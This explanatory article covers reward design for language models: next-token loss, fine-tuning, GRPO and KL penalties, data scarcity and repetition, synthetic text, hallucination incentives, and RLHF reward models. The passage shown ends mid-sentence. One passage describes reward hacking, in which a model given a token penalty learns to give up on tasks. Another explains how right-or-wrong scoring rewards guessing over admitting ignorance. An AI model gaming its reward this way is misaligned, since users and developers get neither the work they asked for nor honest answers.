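# Reward specification for large language models: limited data, fixed rewards and the quality of reasoning

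## What a language model is trained on, and what serves as its reward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first fit the network to a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, and then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. Much of this later work requires a number, called the reward, that separates better responses from worse ones. Reward specification means deciding how to compute that number. Nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer, so every reward in use is a substitute. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, call the reasoning of current models inconsistent and unreliable, and treat reward design as central to improving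 it. How central it is depends partly on what a model learns from at each stage of training.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network reads a text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

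$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1)\; P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_{<T})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the next-token loss, averaged over the texts in the collection:

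$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The token that actually came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The formula contains no term for whether the text is true or well argued, which limits what a model can learn from this loss.

The result is a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how such a model continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave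 his dates in office and stopped.

The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, usually leaving out the prompt tokens so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models. In both cases the model learns to imitate a given response token by token, and the loss gives developers no way to mark a response as one to avoid.

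The training stages are becoming less distinct. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes a middle stage in which developers mix the best web text with worked reasoning, and doubts whether any base model with almost no step-by-step reasoning still exists.

### Learning from its own responses

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on. It receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model is called the policy here because it assigns a probability to each possible response. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the simplest setting, the whole response counts as a single action with a single score at the end, but a rollout can also include running programs, searching the web or using other tools.

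Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as part of the world. In Lambert's example, a thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and that score is hard to dispute. A language model's developers are given no such reward and have to construct one. The intended reward is the score a response would get from a judge who applied exactly what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is the score that training uses.

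Beam, an open model that the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, shows how quickly the proxy reward and the intended reward can diverge. Reflection wanted a model that finishes tasks in few tokens, so it penalized unnecessary ones. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said in an interview that if the penalty is applied naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task" (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). As an invented example, suppose a solved task adds 1 to the reward and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.1. A model that solves a fifth of its tasks, using 5,000 tokens per attempt, averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A model that writes almost nothing averages about zero, so training pushes the model toward giving up. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without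 raising the intended reward.

Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which, he said, a model learns to solve the task and be brief together. At first sight this is odd, since more training on a bad score ought to make things worse. But the invented formula behaves differently once the model is better at the work. At four tasks in five and 3,000 tokens per attempt, the average is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and solving now beats giving up. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, and it pulls in opposite directions depending on how capable the model already is. (The figures are only an illustration, and a model that gives up early may never reach the second case.)

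### Three things that "static" can mean

People sometimes blame weak reasoning on the lack of a "dynamic reward". The phrase can refer to three different situations, which occur at different stages of training.

A language model can learn from text that someone else wrote, as in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. These methods use no reward, only a measure of how well the model fits the text. The model can instead write new responses, which an unchanging rule scores. This fixed reward is usual in reinforcement learning, whether the rule is a program that compares answers with a key or a model trained earlier on human judgments. Developers can also update the rule, or the evidence behind it, as the model changes. Only this last arrangement is strictly a dynamic reward.

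| Stage or method | Text the model learns from | Source of the score | Does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing writing | None | No rule |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen responses by people or models | None | No rule |
| Direct preference optimization | Stored pairs of responses | A recorded preference in each pair | No |
| Reinforcement learning, standard form | The policy's own fresh responses | A reward model or a verifier | No |
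| Reinforcement learning, iterative form | The policy's own fresh responses | A reward model that developers retrain | Yes, between rounds |

Direct preference optimization, in the third row, trains a model directly on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Pan and colleagues consider its reliance on fixed pairs a weakness because the pairs stay the same as the model's behavior changes.

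Experiments at the Chinese company DeepSeek give some idea of how much each kind of freshness helps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of training a small mathematics model on its own correct solutions. One version used only solutions from the model as it was at the start, while the other used solutions from the model as it currently was. Both used the same test for correctness. They did about equally well for a while, and then the version with current solutions pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that the current model and the starting model write nearly the same things early on, but not later. So a good part of what "dynamic" suggests can be achieved without changing the reward rule.

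With a larger model, they also ran two rounds in which they retrained the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data, and then continued training the policy against it. Scores rose in both rounds, with the larger gain in the first. It is hard to attribute the whole gain to the retrained reward model, because each round also included more training and a new reference point for limiting how far the policy could move.

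### From a score to a change in the model

The policy gradient is the standard way of turning scores into changes in the parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, reduces it to a product of two quantities:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand factor is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely under the policy $\pi_\theta$. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the response was. The parameters move along that direction when $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

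A raw score makes a poor $\Psi$. If every response to an easy question scores 1, the score alone would strengthen them all and teach nothing about which to prefer. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than could be expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected score with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

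$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group. Much recent work pairs it with a verifier that gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else, the form that appears in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

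If the policy attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Training makes the two right responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, and the total push up equals the total push down. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so when an attempt goes wrong only in its last line, the good steps before it also get −0.58.

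When all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from the question, however hard or important it is. A right answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only right one among the eight, +1 if four are right, and +0.58 if six are right. *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web, calls the group average a "dynamic baseline". The average moves as the policy improves, but the verifier still gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward is fixed.

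Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Division gives more weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree, and Lambert describes a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop it for that reason. Without division, a single success in eight attempts would have an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, a much smaller gap than the 2.65 and 1 that division produces. Lambert points out that dropping division has a drawback, since a question that the policy solves only once in eight tries may be the kind worth learning from.

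### The leash on the policy

The full GRPO objective has two more parts, both of which hold the policy back. For token $t$ of response $i$, its value is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training raises the average of this value, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the response was generated.

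Clipping does not stop a long series of small steps from ending far away. That is the work of the last term, which contains the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, whether or not the change is an improvement, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives the right one a probability of 0.25. A policy that gives it 0.5 has a divergence of 0.14. At 0.9 the divergence is 0.95, and a policy that always answers correctly reaches 1.39. A policy that always answers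 wrongly has a divergence of only 0.29, because the reference already gives the wrong response a probability of 0.75.

The main reason to limit the policy's divergence is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. As Pan and colleagues describe, the policy drifts during training toward responses unlike any the reward model has seen, where its scores are extrapolations. Such a limit is a divergence budget, which Lambert calls a "KL budget." Some recent work sets no such limit. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, uses a rule-based verifier and omits the KL term. Omitting it is easier to defend when a rule checks answers against a key, because the key stays correct however strange the response looks, though the program that compares them can still make mistakes.

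### Where the computing time now goes

Reinforcement learning was until recently a small part of training, but for some recent models it has taken more computation than pretraining. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still judged that laboratories generally spent little on it, especially compared with pretraining. Lambert's December 2026 lecture compares the two stages for individual models in graphics processor (GPU) hours. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous in January 2025, took 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining and 0.14 million of reinforcement learning, about 5% as much. Beam took under 4.1 million GPU-hours of pretraining and about 7.1 million of reinforcement learning, more than 1.7 times as much. Lambert puts the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining at about four for Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026,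 but had to estimate the number of GPUs used in its pretraining.

GPU-hours somewhat overstate the change because they count machine time, and much of the machine time in reinforcement learning goes to generating responses, which takes less arithmetic per hour than pretraining. The direction of the change is clear even after a large correction for this. The lecture also reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other later training rise from 5% to 55%.

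It is therefore out of date to describe language models as trained only on static text. Beam alone produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. But the number of rollouts is little evidence of whether the rewards were good or whether anyone revised them during training, since a fixed rule can score any number of new responses.

Pan and colleagues observe that the main families of method differ more in what the reward means than in their algorithms. The number $r_i$ may come from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. It may also come from a verifier that checks an answer against a key or runs a program against tests; training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no key exists, as with a proof or an essay, another language model can act as judge, often with a written list of criteria, and a process reward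 can score the separate steps of an argument. Developers can revise any of these scores during training. They can also base scores on what users do with a response and what happens when someone acts on it.

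## Learning from a fixed body of text

Developers apply any reward to a model that pretraining has already shaped, and some errors that people blame on a poor reward begin in pretraining.

### Probable text and true text

The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose ten documents complete the same sentence about a medical myth, seven with the myth and three with the correct statement. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the correct statement 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point. The average loss rises to 1.64 if the model gives the correct statement 0.9 and the myth 0.1, so training would raise the probability of the myth.

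The difficulty with reasoning is that a decisive step has little effect on the average loss. Suppose the answer in a 200-token worked solution depends on one digit. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the loss on that token rises by 2.2, which adds only 0.011 to the average over the solution. Slightly better prediction of commas and common words can offset that increase. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined where an improved training method lowered the loss most. The token to be predicted was often "and", "of" or a closing parenthesis, and the difficulty came from the text before it, such as rare names or messy web markup.

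The average loss is still a useful guide to a model's overall performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that loss on unseen text predicted average benchmark performance across several training methods, in models of up to 600 million parameters. A small drop in loss can also accompany a large improvement on a benchmark. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues' method lowered the loss by 0.03 and raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, by 10.2 points. A lower loss therefore tends to come with a better model, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular step in an argument is sound.

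### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model trained on text free of myths and other errors will still produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. Their clearest example is a stranger's birthday. Nobody can work it out from other information, so a model that has not seen the date in training can only guess.

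In their formal version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers. Some questions are singletons, meaning that their answer appears exactly once among the $N$ training examples. If $sr$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$, then with a probability of at least 99% the base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

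where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person the second term is 0.005, and the third is 0.015, so a well-calibrated model is wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error falls to about 8%. The bound is informative only for large collections.

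According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations that are singletons, meaning they have occurred exactly once, approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements are singletons, about one in five questions from the same source will concern someone whose birthday the text never gives. Training on the text a second time does not help with these questions.

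The calibration term, $\delta$, explains why the model guesses instead of declining to answer. It covers all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, and measures the gap between how often they occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text. If the gap is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the next-token loss, so training tends to close it. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated and has a high loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a database or a calculator and declined all other questions would never hallucinate.

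The proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting a mixture of valid statements and random errors into two piles. Any base model can do the sorting if one accepts the statements to which it gives enough probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Sorting is guesswork for birthdays that the text never gives, so the model must also make errors when writing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already linked calibration to false statements, in a setting without questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the 2023 paper's bound gives no information once the training text is large compared with the number of possible unseen statements, though a further assumption about probabilities repairs it.

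Most reasoning problems have a pattern, so the singleton theorem does not apply to them directly. Kalai and colleagues attribute many errors on such problems to a poor model. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the DeepSeek-V3 model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. The task is difficult partly because these models receive the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K. If the two models learned from similar text, as the researchers assume, a shortage of text does not explain V3's errors.

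### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40, but if it guesses, it can expect to score 70 and make 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, declining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The simple verifier used in much reinforcement learning also favors guessing, since it gives no reward for an honest refusal.

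Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance $c$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The model that guesses 40 times now scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the model that declines keeps its 60. Developers can put the same kind of penalty into a training reward.

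This second claim is about incentives, so neither more text nor a search engine would remove the problem. When a search finds nothing, guessing still improves the model's expected score. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but the claim that test scoring keeps hallucinations common is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues support it with the benchmarks' scoring rules and do not run an experiment that trains a model under different rules.

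### How much text there is

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is about 240 trillion words, at 0.8 English words per token. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. Epoch AI forecast, with 80% confidence, that developers would begin using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

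The same institute's 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was too pessimistic. It was based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and scientific papers, or better, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from the same text several times raised it by a further factor of two to five.

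The date also depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. For a given amount of training computation, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Epoch AI calculated that training at five times that ratio would use up the stock by 2027, and that training at a hundred times the ratio would have used it up by 2025.

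Epoch AI lists the 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The stock of text would support a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ at the usual proportion, a hundred times larger. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. But much of the recent growth has gone into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text, so the stock may last longer than the trend suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining and attributes it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, not to a shortage of text.

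In the long run, the supply of text is still growing more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and a fourfold yearly increase for computation. Text is already scarce in many languages and specialist fields. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. For Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, a filtered web collection may hold only about 100 million tokens.

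### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to pass over the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what each further pass is worth. They started from the Chinchilla law of 2022, which describes the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after one pass over $D$ tokens:

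$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the cost of too small a model, and the third the cost of too little text. The letters $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. For repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced $D$ with a smaller number, the effective data:

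$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean $R = 3$. Each repeat is worth a little less than the one before, and the fitted constant $R^*$, about 15, determines how quickly this value falls. The first repeat is worth 97% as much as the same amount of new text, and the fifteenth is worth 38% as much.

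| Passes | Repeats ($R$) | Effective data, as a multiple of $U$ | Average value per token, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.72 | 93% |
| 16 | 15 | 10.48 | 66% |
| 100 | 99 | 15.98 | 16% |

The effective data never exceeds 16 times the unique text, however many passes the developers make. The popular rule that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text comes from the first rows of the table. In a direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

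### When repetition starts to hurt

In this formula, another pass over the data may add nothing, but it never makes the model worse. Real models can get worse because they overfit, memorizing particular passages at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including models trained for 44 passes, and acknowledged that their formula does not describe it. Kim and colleagues also found that too many passes over 200 million tokens of web text raised the loss. Without stronger countermeasures against overfitting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

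Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the model or halving the unique text doubles the cost of each repeat. The resulting advice reverses that of 2023, which favored smaller models and more passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while a fuller version of the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 19.34 for the first model and 17.73 for the second.

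Part of the damage came from training settings suited to plentiful text. Weight decay, usually set to 0.1, shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, which makes memorizing harder. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed about thirty times the usual strength, and with that setting the loss fell steadily as the models grew. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

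*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, did better than ordinary left-to-right models when trained on repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 compared with 3.48 for the diffusion model. Hiding random tokens from an ordinary model during training still gave it an extra gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

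The four-pass rule has a further limit, because Qin and colleagues found that $R^*$ falls as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter rises. Their fitted values imply an $R^*$ of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and about 2 for one with 3 billion. An $R^*$ of 2 would cap the effective data at three times the unique text instead of sixteen. On their analysis, four passes are the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters with the usual proportion of text, and larger models should be trained with fewer. This is an extrapolation from models of at most 600 million parameters, and the 2023 test at 8.7 billion was more favorable to four passes. If the extrapolation holds, Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens is too high for the largest models, because it counts repeated passes.

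Developers can repeat scarce text far more times when they mix it with plenty of fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments, many with a small German collection inside a large English one, and found that 15 to 20 passes over the scarce part could be best. For a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million German tokens to train on, the best mixture was 1.9% German, which meant about 20 passes through the German text during some 54 billion tokens of training. They also found that using slightly worse text can work better than repeating the best text. By 30 billion training tokens, a collection drawn from the top tenth of web pages by quality gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top hundredth alone.

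### Making new text

Developers can also have a language model write new text. The mildest form is paraphrase, in which a model rewrites existing pages as questions and answers, tables or encyclopedia entries. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rephrased pages made pretraining three to ten times as fast. In their own experiments, with up to 16 paraphrases of each document, paraphrasing beat plain repetition only for small models with little text. They project that it stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, or at four times the usual proportion of text. The two findings are compatible, because reaching a given loss sooner is different from reaching a lower loss in the end. (The paraphrasing model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might add more.)

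Training on wholly synthetic text carries a different risk, known as model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) recounts how Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of models learns from the output of the last, rare material disappears and the output drifts toward the average. Suppose one document in a hundred contains a rare but correct point, and a model that copies frequencies perfectly writes a hundred new documents. Each has a 1% chance of including the point, so there is a 37% chance that none does. If none does and the next model learns only from these documents, the point is lost permanently.

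Developers can instead keep the original documents and add each new batch to them. The rare point then stays in the collection, and the random error stays bounded. The first new batch makes up half the collection, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the variance they add is a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth of what a complete replacement would add. These fractions sum to less than 0.65, however many rounds follow. The example assumes that the model reproduces frequencies without systematic bias. A model consistently biased toward bland text would still dilute the human writing, but would not remove it.

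The web of 2026 is closer to a mix in which AI text accumulates alongside human text than to one in which it replaces human text completely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July. Among pages published since ChatGPT appeared, the share was over a third, according to TechRadar's report on the same research, *The death of the human web?* Developers who rely on old archives avoid most of this text, but they also miss whatever people have learned since.

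Synthetic text is more useful when something outside the model selects it. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that such text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can also check much of the work. In DeepSeek's experiments, described earlier, a model learned from its own correct solutions, and the answer key used to select them supplied information that the model did not have. These solutions are reasoning traces, which show the steps between question and answer that ordinary text often leaves out. Producing them requires problems with known answers, which are also scarce. The model still learns the traces by imitation, including any bad step that happened to end in a right answer. Program code may provide some of the same benefit. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into their training text, scores on a simple reasoning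 test called bAbI jumped, possibly because following a program requires keeping track of changing values.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is often a stronger model, trained longer or on more text, but it need not be. Kim and colleagues trained eight models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the starting values and the order of the text. Averaging the models' predictions gave better results than any single model. They then trained a new model of the same size to imitate the average, and this student kept 83% of the gain. They estimate that using stronger weight decay and increasing the size and number of the averaged models without limit would match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much text. So, at least at this small scale, models can learn more from a fixed body of text than they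 do with standard training.

Other developers now buy text made for the purpose. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Snorkel AI, valued at more than $3.5 billion, has moved from selling labeling tools to selling finished datasets. In one project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and labeled 3,200 records by hand to check and refine the rules. The resulting model identified a type of cancer patient with 93% accuracy. The hospital already had plenty of records, but the project had to add the specialists' judgment of them.

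## Turning human comparisons into a reward

Many qualities that people want in a response, such as clarity and usefulness, have no answer key, and nobody can write a reliable rule for them. But most people can say which of two responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a score and trains the policy on it. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* was an early demonstration, using Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

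### Collecting the comparisons

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 human comparisons of model answers. They took prompts from two collections of real conversations with chatbots, sampling them to cover a range of topics, languages and levels of difficulty. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five people then compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

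The choice of pairs matters because a reward model learns only from the differences that annotators see. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers generated several long reports on each question and kept only the best two, reasoning that an obviously weak report teaches little about finer distinctions. The drawback is that a policy may well produce terrible reports during training, and a reward model trained only on good reports has no examples of them to learn from.

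### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding an output that gives a single number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Annotators supply choices and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives in its standard form:

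$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}))}\right)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y^{+}$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y^{-}$ the other one. If the reward model puts the chosen response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores strongly.

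The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response leaves the loss unchanged, so no particular score means "correct" or "good enough". The formula also places all responses to a prompt on one scale. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The model fits a gap of 0.85 points to each pair and predicts that 84% prefer A to C, even if the real share is different. If half the annotators like brief answers and half like detailed ones, both kinds get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

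### Optimizing within a divergence budget

With the fitted reward $\hat r$ in place, developers look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le K$$

where $K$ is the divergence budget, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In practice most of them subtract a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ instead of setting a hard limit. The best policy then has a simple form:

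$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores two points higher, the higher-scoring response gets a probability of 88% with $\beta = 1$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.5$. Reinforcement learning approaches this policy step by step. OpenAI used PPO with a penalty of this kind for a million summaries.

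Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no further training of the policy. The model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by turning the formula for $\pi^*$ around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, the gap in reward between two responses must equal

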